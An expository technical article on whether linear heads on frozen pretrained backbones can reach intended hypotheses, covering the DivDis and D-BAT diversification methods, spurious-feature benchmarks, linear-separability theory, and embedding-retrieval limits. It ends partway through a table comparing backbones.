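# Does pretraining fix which hypotheses small heads on frozen features can learn?

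## What is a head, and when can it reach a hypothesis?

Supervised machine learning fits a rule to labelled examples. Often the examples don't determine the rule, because two rules can agree on every training example and differ on later inputs. Diversification methods train several classifiers that fit the same labels but disagree on additional unlabelled data, then choose among them once a little more information is available. To save computation, the classifiers can share a large neural network already trained on a bigger task and differ only in a thin final layer. If the shared network stays fixed, the classifiers can only recombine what it already computes, so whether the intended rule is still among the options depends on that earlier training, known as pretraining.

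Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would score perfectly on the training images and on any held-out images from the same source. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which rule the designers meant.

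Here the animal rule is the intended concept. The background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in training but not where people will use the model. The animal and the background predict the same label on every training image, a condition called complete correlation. Ordinary training still settles on one rule, which tends to be the one based on the simplest predictive feature. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It favors the background in this case, because a patch of green is simpler than the shape of a cow.

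### Backbones, heads and reachable hypotheses

A backbone is a pretrained network that turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 of them. A head is a small classifier on top of the backbone, usually a linear one. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and takes the sign of the total:

h(x) = sign(w·φ(x) + b)

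The head predicts "cow" if the total is positive and "camel" if it is negative. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights, and the head predicts the class with the largest total. A backbone is frozen if φ stays the same while training adjusts w and b.

Suppose a toy backbone has only two features, a and g. Feature a is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and g is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The weights (1, 0) give the animal rule, (0, 1) the background rule, and (1, 1) a blend. All three heads are right on every training image, because the cows are always on grass and the camels on sand. For a cow on sand, the animal head outputs +1, the background head −1, and the blend 0.

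A hypothesis is any rule that assigns labels to inputs, and it is reachable on a given backbone if some head of the allowed kind computes it to a stated accuracy. That accuracy must be measured on images where the candidate rules differ. On the training set alone, the background head matches the animal rule perfectly, so the animal rule would count as reachable even if the backbone's features carried no information about animals. The usual safeguard is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across groups of test images that share the same label and spurious feature. A classifier that uses only the background scores zero on this measure, compared with 50% for random guessing.

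### The DivDis procedure

DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, has a diversification stage and a disambiguation stage. In the diversification stage, each head outputs a probability for every class, and the loss has three terms.

The cross-entropy term trains each head to fit the labelled data. For each labelled image, a head's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct class. This term does not make the heads learn different rules, since it can be zero even when both learn the background rule.

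The mutual information term acts on the unlabelled images. For two heads with predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ it is

I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) · log [ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. It is zero when knowing one head's answer is no help in guessing the other's. Suppose the unlabelled set contains cows and camels on grass and sand in equal numbers. An animal head and a background head then produce each of the four pairs of answers a quarter of the time, and their mutual information is zero. Two copies of the background head have mutual information log 2, about 0.69, which is the maximum. So do the background head and its exact opposite. This last case is why Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement: a head and its mirror image disagree about everything while relying on the same feature.

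The remaining term keeps the proportions of predicted labels sensible. A head that answers "cow" for every unlabelled image has zero mutual information with any other head, so the first two terms leave a loophole for a flexible network that can tell labelled from unlabelled images. DivDis closes it with a penalty on the divergence between each head's overall label proportions and a preset distribution, typically the proportions in the labelled data. The full objective is

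Σᵢ cross-entropy(i) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ mutual information(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ divergence(i),

with λ₁ and λ₂ as weights that the experimenter sets.

Disambiguation chooses one head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how far the heads' predictions differ, obtains true labels for the top few (16 in most of the experiments), and keeps the head with the most correct answers. Labelling a random subset also works but takes more labels. A person can also choose a head without any new labels, by looking at heat maps of the image regions that most affect each head's prediction and picking the head that depends on the right region.

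Lee and colleagues show that m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ² random labels suffice to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best heads. For two heads, a gap of 0.5 and 95% confidence, this is 36 labels. The bound only compares heads with one another, so it holds even when all of them are poor.

### D-BAT and the choice of disagreement measure

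A method published at about the same time does without the shared network. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train entirely separate models one after the other and call the procedure D-BAT. The first model gets ordinary training. The second starts from random weights and has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first, now fixed, on unlabelled images. For a two-class problem the penalty on each unlabelled image is

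−log( p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) ),

where p₁(0) is the first model's probability for class 0, and so on. The expression inside the brackets is the probability that the two models give different answers if each draws its answer independently. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together, but found the process unstable. It also tended to produce two fairly complicated rules and lose the simplest one, which may after all be the right one.

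They prove that the idea works in a small idealised case. Two binary features, say colour and shape, both match the label on all training data, and the first model uses colour. The unlabelled data contain only the combinations that never occur in training. The second model must disagree with the first on all of those combinations while still fitting the training labels, so it has to use shape. In the theorem, the second model receives the value of shape as an input. A real network has to compute that value from pixels, and a head on a frozen backbone has to recover it from the backbone's features.

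The two groups disagreed about the loss. Pagliardini and colleagues argued that mutual information is the wrong measure in theory, because two models with exactly opposite predictions have maximal mutual information and so don't count as diverse. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that which loss works better depends on the unlabelled data. They define the spurious ratio as the share of images on which the spurious rule gives the correct label. At a ratio of 0 (only cows on sand and camels on grass), the animal and background rules conflict on every image, which D-BAT's loss favours. At 0.5 the two rules are statistically independent, which DivDis's loss favours. On image pairs that joined a digit to a photograph, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the ratio moved away from a method's best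 value. The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces, where raising the ratio from 0 to 0.5 lowered D-BAT's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.8% and raised that of a sequential version of DivDis from 84.8% to 86.1%.

### Which parameters move during training

DivDis as published does not freeze its backbone. The update step in Lee and colleagues' algorithm applies the gradient of all three loss terms to all the network's parameters, and their appendix states that the heads share all weights except those of the last layer. In one small experiment, a network with two heads had 3,428 parameters and one with four heads had 3,496, so each head had 34 parameters and the shared part had 3,360. All of these parameters could change while the heads were learning to disagree.

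When the backbone is trained along with the heads, the gradient from the mutual information term that pushes a head away from the background rule also reaches the shared layers, where it can build up a feature that was faint or missing at the start. With a frozen backbone, only w and b can change, so pretraining fixes the set of reachable hypotheses before anyone supplies a label. Freezing is more restrictive but takes much less compute, because the backbone processes each image only once. The experimenter stores the features, and training any number of heads on them is then about as much work as logistic regression.

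Training the pair of heads is slightly harder than logistic regression because the combined objective is not convex, whereas cross-entropy for a linear head on fixed features is. Swapping the two heads in a good solution gives an equally good solution, but the midpoint between the two solutions is a pair of identical heads, which the mutual information term penalises most.

Commenting on an earlier diversification method by Damien Teney and co-workers, which placed its classifiers on a pretrained encoder, Pagliardini and colleagues warned that a feature the encoder has already discarded through simplicity bias is "effectively lost". They did not measure this effect. The concern is strongest for an encoder trained on the ambiguous data itself. A backbone pretrained to distinguish hundreds of kinds of object is less likely to have discarded animal shapes, because they help with that task, even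 if the cow and camel photographs can be classified without them.

### Waterbirds, Waterbirds-CC and MNIST-CIFAR

Most experiments on this question use a few artificial test sets. The best known is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each class appears on its matching background, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

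Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on these images in the standard way. Its average accuracy, weighted by the training set's group proportions, was 97.3%, and its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%.

Methods that give rare groups extra weight can use those few exceptions in the training set. Lee and colleagues removed them to make Waterbirds-CC, which keeps only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land for training, so bird and background are completely correlated. Its unlabelled set is the original validation images without their labels. Bird and background are independent in that set, which suits the mutual information loss.

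| Method on Waterbirds-CC | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.0% |
| Plain ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, member chosen with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis without the label-proportion term | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Lee and colleagues' central result is the gap between 34.8% and 82.4%. Using extra labels to choose a member of the plain ensemble barely improved its result, which suggests that neither member had learned the bird rule well. The label-proportion term accounts for about five points, though results without it varied by nearly as much between runs.

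These figures come from a network whose shared layers changed during diversification, so they are not evidence that heads on a frozen backbone would do as well. They are also hard to compare with later ones because, according to Benoit and colleagues, the DivDis experiments used a rebuilt copy of Waterbirds. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods on a standard public copy, where the scores varied widely with the backbone.

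In MNIST-CIFAR, one feature is much simpler than the other. Each input joins a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST to a small colour photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the training set, every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck. In the test set, the pairing is random and the label depends only on the vehicle. A classifier can tell the digits apart almost by the brightness of the middle pixels alone, so with standard training it uses only the digit and gets 50% accuracy on the test set.

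DivDis exceeded 75% here. D-BAT reached 73.3% on its own version of the dataset when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when the photographs in those images showed other categories, such as frogs and cats.

### Four situations for the intended concept

The intended concept can be in one of four situations on a frozen backbone, and the toy features above are enough to distinguish them. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy any head could achieve for the animal rule, regardless of how its weights are set.

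| Situation | Toy features | Best linear head | Best head of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly decodable | a and g | 100% | 100% |
| Present but not linearly decodable | g and the product a·g | 0% | 100% |
| Decodable but entangled | g + a and 0.1·a, each with noise of size 0.1 | about 84% | about 84% |
| Absent | g only | 0% | 0% |

A concept is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the features predicts it accurately. Researchers usually test this by training a linear head, called a linear probe, with labels for the concept itself, on data where the concept varies independently of the spurious feature.

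The features g and a·g determine the animal, because their product is a. No weighted sum of the two can reproduce that product, so the best linear head gets three of the four groups right and the fourth entirely wrong. A head with one hidden layer could get all four right. Whether a hypothesis is reachable therefore depends on the kind of head.

Entangled features encode the concept along a direction that overlaps with that of another feature. In the toy case, a cow shifts the two features by (1, 0.1) and grass shifts them by (1, 0), nearly the same direction. When animal and background conflict, their shifts cancel in the first feature, leaving only noise, and only the small shift in the second feature still indicates the animal. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, no head can exceed about 84% accuracy on those images. The problem is worse when animal and background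 always match in training, because the first feature then separates the classes twenty times as widely as the second, so a head that relies on it fits the labels with much smaller weights.

A concept such as animal species is absent if the backbone gives a cow on grass and a camel on grass the same features. No head can then separate them, however much labelled data it is trained on. One cause is feature suppression, in which a feature is weakened or lost from a representation because another already serves the training objective.

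Real backbones rarely fit neatly into one row. With thousands of real-valued features, some trace of almost any visible property probably survives, and whether it counts as entangled or absent depends on the noise and the required accuracy.

### From an existing head to a chosen one

The backbone and the kind of head determine whether a suitable head exists, but training may not find it. When animal and background are completely correlated in the labelled data, the labels fit the animal rule and the background rule equally well, so which rule the head learns depends on the unlabelled images and the biases of the training process.

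Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement among rules does not by itself guarantee that any of them beats chance. For 512 unlabelled images, they construct 1,023 rules that all fit the training labels. No two of these rules agree on more than half of the images, and none beats chance against the true labels. The construction starts with a result from coding theory, that there are 1,024 strings of 512 bits in which any two differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the bits at the same positions in every string preserves these differences, so one string can be made to match the true labelling. That string is discarded, and each of the others gives one rule's labels for the images.

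The proof assumes classifiers flexible enough to produce every possible labelling. It shows that such a useless set exists, but not that training would find it. Linear heads on a frozen backbone are normally far less flexible than the proof assumes. Freezing the backbone may make the intended rule unreachable, but it can also exclude many useless rules that would otherwise satisfy the disagreement term.

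Training can also miss a reachable rule because a shortcut is easier to learn. Pagliardini and colleagues note that their method fails when it is easier to distinguish the unlabelled images from the training images than to learn a different feature. The second model can then make the same predictions as the first on anything that looks like training data and different predictions on everything else.

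Selection can only choose among the heads that training produces, so Benoit and colleagues skip it in their experiments and assume an oracle that always picks the best available head. When the set includes a good head, very few labels can be enough to pick it. On MNIST-CIFAR, it took one label, for an image on which the heads disagreed. Someone must be able to label such images correctly, which is not a problem with cars and trucks.

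Low final worst-group accuracy can come from a failure at any of these points. To locate the failure, an experimenter can train a linear probe on balanced, labelled data and compare its accuracy with that of the best diversified head. If the probe performs poorly, that suggests a problem with the backbone. If the probe performs well but even the best head does not, that suggests a problem with how the heads were trained. If the best head performs well but the chosen one does not, the problem is in the selection.

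## What can a linear head on fixed features express?

A linear head separates inputs with one flat boundary in feature space. The boundary is a line for two features and a plane for three. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. The head can express a hypothesis only if some hyperplane separates the two classes that the hypothesis defines.

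### The exclusive-or example

In the toy backbone, feature a represents the animal and g the ground. If the designers want to know whether an animal is in its usual habitat, the label should be +1 for a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and −1 for the other two combinations. This is the exclusive-or pattern: the label depends on whether the two properties match, and neither property alone helps predict it. A head with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b would have to meet four conditions.

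| Input | Head's total | Required sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | w₁ + w₂ + b | positive |
| Camel on sand | −w₁ − w₂ + b | positive |
| Cow on sand | w₁ − w₂ + b | negative |
| Camel on grass | −w₁ + w₂ + b | negative |

The two totals that must be positive add up to 2b, and so do the two that must be negative, so b would have to be both positive and negative. No head can therefore meet all four conditions, but many meet three. For example, weights (1, 1) with b = −1 fail only for the camel on sand.

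Diversification cannot overcome this limit. Suppose the labelled images show only cows, with +1 for those on grass and −1 for those on sand. Both the habitat rule and a rule based only on the ground fit these labels. The unlabelled images show camels on both kinds of ground. Any head that fits the cows must have a positive w₂, so its total is always higher for a camel on grass than for a camel on sand. It can label both camels +1, both −1, or only the one on grass +1. The intended answer is to label only the camel on sand +1, which no head that fits the cows can do, however many heads are trained.

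If D-BAT's first model learned the ground rule here, its second model would have to disagree with it about every camel. Only the habitat rule does that while fitting the cows. A flexible network could learn the habitat rule, but a linear head on a and g can disagree with the first model about at most half of the camels, assuming equal numbers on grass and sand.

With a third feature equal to the product a·g, a linear head can express the habitat rule exactly, using the weights (0, 0, 1). Either the backbone has to compute that product or the head needs a hidden layer to form it.

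### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can produce

Four inputs have 16 possible labellings, and a straight line can produce 14 of them for the toy points. The two exceptions are the exclusive-or labelling and its opposite. In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, published a count for any number of points N and features d:

L(N, d) = 2 · [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The formula applies to points in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on one line.

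The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a hyperplane that produces it can pass through the new point, since a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a point removes one dimension, so L(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways, and L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1). For example, three points have 8 labellings in a plane and 6 on a line, so four points in a plane have 8 + 6 = 14.

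A linear head can produce 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points in a plane, and 382 of the 1,048,576 labellings of twenty. With two features, it therefore can't produce nearly all of the possible labellings once there are more than a handful of inputs. With 2,048 features the same happens, but only with many more inputs, and the change is very abrupt.

| Points in general position | Share of labellings reachable with 2,048 features |
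|---|---|
| up to 2,049 | all |
| 4,000 | about 94% |
| 4,098 | half |
| 4,200 | about 6% |
| 4,795 (size of the Waterbirds training set) | less than 1 in 10²³ |

### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A linear head on a ResNet-50 can fit 2,000 images perfectly even with labels chosen by coin toss. The features only need to differ from image to image, as they do for ordinary photographs, and don't need to contain any information about the labels. On new images, the head would be right about half the time. Fitting a few hundred examples of a concept is therefore no evidence that a linear head can express the concept, so a linear probe has to be scored on images it was not trained on.

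A perfect fit to all 4,795 Waterbirds images would be more informative, because a linear head almost certainly couldn't fit that many random labels. The features would have to contain information correlated with the real labels. But if bird and background are completely correlated, that information could be about the background.

A head can also need fewer examples than the number of features suggests. Suppose all the feature vectors have length at most 1, and a hyperplane separates the classes with every point at least a distance γ, called the margin, away from it. A 1962 theorem by Albert Novikoff shows that the perceptron, a simple procedure that adjusts the weights after each mistake, then makes at most 4/γ² mistakes, however many features there are. The bound is 400 mistakes for a margin of 0.1 and 40,000 for a margin of 0.01. Even when a suitable hyperplane exists, a tiny margin can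 make the concept impractical to learn.

*Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces* (Ben-David, Eiron and Simon, 2002) used this theorem to show that even very simple rules can have small margins. Its example is the set of rules "x is at most k" on the numbers 1 to n. A linear head can express all of these rules using x as its only feature, but no choice of features gives them all a margin above 2/√(log n).

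### Can one set of features serve every concept?

A designer might hope to build a universal backbone, with a modest number of features that would let linear heads express any concept people might want. Theorists have studied a version of this problem in which the features can be any function of the input.

A set of concepts can be written as a table with a row for each concept, a column for each input and a label of +1 or −1 in each cell. If linear heads on the same d features can compute every concept, each label is the sign of a total w·φ(x), and the table of totals has rank at most d (counting the constant b as a feature). The sign rank of a table is the smallest rank of any table of real numbers with the same signs. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) note in *Approximate is Good Enough* that the sign rank of the label table equals the smallest number of features that lets linear heads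 compute every concept exactly. It can be far below the number of concepts. For example, a thousand concepts of the form "longer than k centimetres" need only two features, the length and a constant.

Ben-David and colleagues showed that linear heads on a small number of features can rarely express a whole collection of concepts, even when the collection has a small VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the collection can label in every possible way. It is 3 for lines in a plane and 2,049 for linear heads on 2,048 features. A learner who knows the collection needs few examples if its VC dimension is small, even when linear heads need many features to express it.

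Most collections of concepts with bounded VC dimension need many features before a linear head can express every concept in them. Among collections of n concepts on n inputs with VC dimension below 2d, for some fixed d, all but a vanishing share need more than about n^(1 − 1/d − 1/2^d) features as n grows. With d = 10 the exponent is about 0.9, which suggests a scale of 250,000 features for a million inputs. Memorising the inputs by giving each its own feature takes a million.

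The proof compares the number of tables that r features can produce with the number of tables that have a small VC dimension. Placing n points and n hyperplanes in r dimensions takes only about 2nr numbers, which limits the first count. For the second, Ben-David and colleagues start with a table of 1s and 0s that has many 1s but no large rectangle filled with 1s. Any table with a VC dimension of 2d or more must contain such a rectangle, so this table's VC dimension is below 2d. Changing 1s to 0s can't create a rectangle of 1s, so every table made this way also has a VC dimension below 2d. There are far more of these tables than a small number of features can produce.

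This argument proves that hard collections are typical but doesn't identify one. In 2001 Jürgen Forster found a bound for specific tables, proving that the sign rank of an N × N table is at least N divided by the table's largest singular value. This singular value is small when the rows are nearly uncorrelated. In a Hadamard table any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns, so the bound is √N.

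The exclusive-or rule belongs to a family of this kind. Given some binary attributes, the product of any subset of them is a concept called a parity, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. With 24 attributes there are 2²⁴ parities, and by Forster's bound a linear head needs at least 4,096 features to express them all, twice as many as a ResNet-50 has. *On the smallest possible dimension and the largest possible margin* (Forster and Simon, 2006) gives further bounds on the number of features and the margin.

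### Random features and a single neuron

In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) asked whether fixed features could approximate a single artificial neuron, a much simpler target than the vast numbers of concepts in the tables above. The neuron is a ReLU, which outputs w·x + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. The features come from a distribution chosen without knowledge of the target neuron, and training sets only the weights on them.

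Their warm-up case is a linear target in d dimensions. If each random feature measures the input along a random direction, r features span a random r-dimensional subspace. On average, this subspace contains a fraction r/d of the target's squared length. If r is at most d/2, the squared error is almost certainly at least a quarter of the target's variance, whatever the weights. A learner that could choose its own direction would need only one feature to fit the target.

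Approximating the ReLU neuron takes exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. If the average squared error is at most 1/50, then the number of features times the size of the largest weight must be at least e^(cd)/(200d⁴), for some constant c. The proof uses a sine-like wave along a random direction. This wave is almost uncorrelated with any function fixed in advance, so the features can't approximate it with modest weights. A sum of a modest number of ReLU neurons produces the wave, so the features can't approximate every neuron in the sum with modest weights either, because adding those approximations would approximate the wave.

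Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the weights could be removed. Kamath and colleagues proved this, showing that the number of features must be exponential in d whatever the weights are.

Both results concern squared error on normally distributed inputs and allow the neuron to have very large weights. In Yehudai and Shamir's theorem, the weight vector has length d³. For d = 100, the weighted sum entering the neuron has a standard deviation of a million, so a squared error of 1/50 is an extremely strict target. A head that only has to get the sign right could succeed with a far larger squared error.

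The theorem is also only partly relevant to pretrained backbones. One version covers any features fixed in advance, including those of a trained network, but it proves only that there is some neuron a linear head on those features cannot express. Pretraining selects features that are useful for tasks people care about, and the theorem gives no reason to think that this neuron corresponds to one of those tasks. Yehudai and Shamir were mainly interested in the contrast with ordinary training. Gradient descent learns a single neuron easily when it can adjust the neuron's own weights, but a frozen backbone prevents that adjustment.

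### How much changes when small errors are acceptable

A reachable hypothesis only has to be accurate to a stated level, so bounds on exact representation may be too pessimistic. Ben-David and colleagues allowed errors, but only on a share of inputs that shrinks to zero as the number of inputs grows. Kamath and colleagues instead fixed the error rate at a constant ε. They found that if the distribution of inputs is known, the number of features needed has an upper bound that depends on ε and the VC dimension but not on the number of inputs.

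If a collection of concepts has a small VC dimension, a limited list of representatives can approximate all of it, with every concept agreeing with some representative on all but a share ε of inputs. A linear head on a backbone with one feature per representative can therefore approximate any concept in the collection with error at most ε. For one collection of VC dimension 2 on 2ⁿ inputs, representing every concept exactly takes a number of features exponential in n, while allowing an error rate of ε reduces the number to the order of 1/ε².

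This result doesn't rule out failures caused by spurious features, because the error rate is an average over inputs and all the errors can fall in one small group. For example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. A backbone with a guaranteed error of at most 2% on that distribution could get every one of them wrong, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The guarantee is useful here only if it holds for a distribution in which the groups are balanced.

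The ceiling also grows exponentially with the VC dimension, and Kamath and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable. Their example resembles using one backbone for many unrelated concepts. Each input has n independent binary attributes, and each attribute defines one concept. The number of features needed for linear heads to beat chance by a fixed amount on all n concepts grows in proportion to n. But at a 10% error rate the bound is only a few hundredths of n, so it does not rule out 2,048 features being enough for tens of thousands of independent attributes.

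Parities still require many features under squared error, because all 2ⁿ parities on n attributes are uncorrelated with one another. The heads on d features form a d-dimensional space, and the shares of the parities that lie in that space add up to at most d, so the space captures on average at most d/2ⁿ of each parity. If the loss is half the squared error, its average over the parities is at least ½(1 − d/2ⁿ), and reducing that average to ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)·2ⁿ features. For 20 attributes and ε = 0.1, that is about 840,000 features.

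The toy example is the case n = 2, where the four parities are the constant, a, g and a·g. A head on a and g captures the first three completely and none of the fourth.

Nobody has proved a comparable limit for accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, so it is unknown whether a moderate number of features could give, say, 90% accuracy on every parity. Kamath and colleagues show that proving such a limit would be hard, because a sufficiently strong bound for any explicit collection would also prove that certain two-layer circuits must be very large, which is a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

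### Worst-case concepts and human concepts

These results rule out a backbone that lets a linear head express every concept, but they give little reason to expect that a particular concept such as "waterbird" will be inexpressible. Ben-David and colleagues make the same point, asking "who cares about the vast majority?" if the important classes embed well. Their examples of easy classes include conjunctions, such as "has webbed feet and a long bill and no crest". With n binary attributes, n features are enough for all 3ⁿ conjunctions. The same n features are enough for all decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides.

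Concepts that people have names for also tend to correlate with many other visible properties. A waterbird differs from a landbird in its bill, feet, posture and plumage, and a head can add up weak evidence from all of these. A parity offers no such partial evidence, since knowing all but one of its attributes gives no information about the answer.

Some concepts that people use readily can be hard for a linear head to learn because they depend on a relation between two things, such as whether two shapes are the same or whether a caption matches its picture. These concepts have the exclusive-or structure, so a linear head can't decode them from features that describe each item separately. The theory gives a reason to doubt that a linear head can learn relational concepts in particular, but whether a given backbone computes the relation has to be measured.

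### A test case in document search

Search engines based on embeddings have the same structure as linear heads on a frozen backbone. A network turns each document into a vector once, and the search engine stores the vector. The network also turns each query into a vector, and the search engine returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query vector. The stored document vectors act as fixed features, and the query vector acts as the weights of a head. Returning the right documents means finding a hyperplane with exactly those documents on one side.

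Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d it takes for every set of k documents out of n to be the answer to some query. They scale all vectors to length 1 and require a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the relevant and irrelevant documents. The query vectors for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so there is room for only a limited number:

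C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, every set of 100 documents requires at least 425 dimensions, and every set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search typically uses fewer than 1,000.

If no margin is required between scores, four dimensions are enough to pick out any pair from any number of documents, provided that the document vectors lie along a suitable curve. But the gaps between scores become extremely small as documents are added, so rounding or noise would break the arrangement.

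Weller and colleagues also ran a best-case experiment without text, in which gradient descent adjusted the document and query vectors directly to produce every pair. About 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives a lower bound of 4. Gradient descent may have missed solutions with far fewer dimensions. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for every pair among about 4 million documents.

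They then built a dataset called LIMIT, in which each document lists things that a fictional person likes. Each query has the form "who likes X?" and two correct answers. Across the 1,000 queries, the answers cover nearly every pair of 46 people, whose documents are mixed into a collection of 50,000. Leading embedding models of the time, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. When the search was limited to the 46 relevant documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents together with the queries, answered every query correctly.

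The dimension limit can't explain why models fail on the 46-document version of LIMIT, although Weller and colleagues present LIMIT as an illustration of that limit. In their own experiment without text, 12 dimensions were enough for this version. Cover's count also implies that a hyperplane in 1,024 dimensions can separate any two of 46 documents in general position from the rest. The models failed to place documents and queries so that the wording of each query determined the right hyperplane. Training one model on similar examples with other items raised the share of correct documents that it ranked in its top ten from almost zero to only 2.8%.

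Unlike a search query, a head trained on labels has weights that don't have to come from a sentence. It could easily fit the 46 documents, but that fit would give no information about the next person's preferences. For both queries and heads, the number of dimensions is a poor guide to whether a useful concept is reachable. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't predict which kinds of combination will fail.

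### When too many hypotheses are reachable

When a concept is missing, the obvious response is to allow more hypotheses by adding features or making the head more flexible. But then disagreement among the heads no longer narrows the search in diversification. Benoit and colleagues used a Hadamard code to construct 1,023 useless rules for 512 images, and the toy example contains the smallest interesting case.

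| Labelling | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Reachable from a and g? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | yes |
| Ground (g) | + | − | + | − | yes |
| Animal (a) | + | + | − | − | yes |
| Habitat (a·g) | + | − | − | + | no |

Any two of these rows agree in exactly two of the four columns. Adding the opposite of each row gives eight labellings, and a row and its opposite agree in none. If the animal rule is correct, each of the other seven labellings is right on half of the inputs or on none. All seven are therefore useless, even though they are as diverse as possible by the loss's measure.

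Larger tables come from repeated doubling. Each doubling places two copies of the current table side by side and two more underneath, with the signs reversed in the bottom-right copy. Any two rows of the new table still agree in exactly half of the columns. With the opposites included, a table for N images has 2N labellings, which gives the 1,024 strings used in the 512-image construction. One labelling matches the true labels, and the other 2N − 1 are useless.

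Restricting the heads leaves fewer labellings to search. A thousand unlabelled images have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, or about 10³⁰¹, and linear heads on two features can produce at most 999,002 of them. In the four-image example, linear heads on a and g exclude the habitat rule and its opposite. This removes two of the seven useless alternatives if the animal rule is the intended one, but it removes the correct answer if the habitat rule is.

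With a backbone as wide as ResNet-50, linearity alone may not restrict which labellings a head can produce. Suppose there are 512 unlabelled images and at most 1,537 training images, for a total of at most 2,049. If their features are in general position, a linear head can fit the training labels and produce any labelling on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues' worst case then applies to linear heads on a frozen backbone as it does to an unrestricted network. The head becomes restricted once the images well outnumber the features or the training procedure penalises large weights.

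A penalty on large weights favours hypotheses that separate the classes by a wide margin in the backbone's feature space. Whether the intended concept has a wide margin depends on how pretraining arranged the features. Linear heads on two backbones with 2,048 features each can produce the same number of labellings, even if the backbones give wide margins to entirely different concepts.

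## How much does the choice of pretrained model decide?

Benoit and colleagues tested how much diversification depends on the backbone by starting DivDis and D-BAT from ten different networks. Eight were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and two started from random weights. Because the eight pretrained networks were trained on the same photographs, the differences between them come mainly from their design and pretraining task.

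Five of the eight pretrained models were ResNet-50s, and the other three were vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into small patches and process them as a sequence. One ResNet-50 and one ViT had supervised pretraining, meaning they learned to predict ImageNet's category labels. Another ResNet-50 learned the same task on images with small disturbances designed to mislead it. The remaining five models were pretrained without labels. MoCo-v2 and SimCLRv2 train a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph. SwAV does something similar with clusters of images. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and MAE hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing patches.

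The experiments used Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in several styles. On Office-Home, the networks trained on product photographs and clip art and were tested on ordinary photographs. The table gives percent accuracy, for the worst group on Waterbirds-CC and on average for Office-Home. The D-BAT columns are for its second model, and the DivDis columns are for the better of two heads, chosen by an oracle.

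| Backbone | Waterbirds-CC: plain training | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: plain training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| MoCo-v2 (ResNet-50) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Adversarially robust ResNet-50 | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
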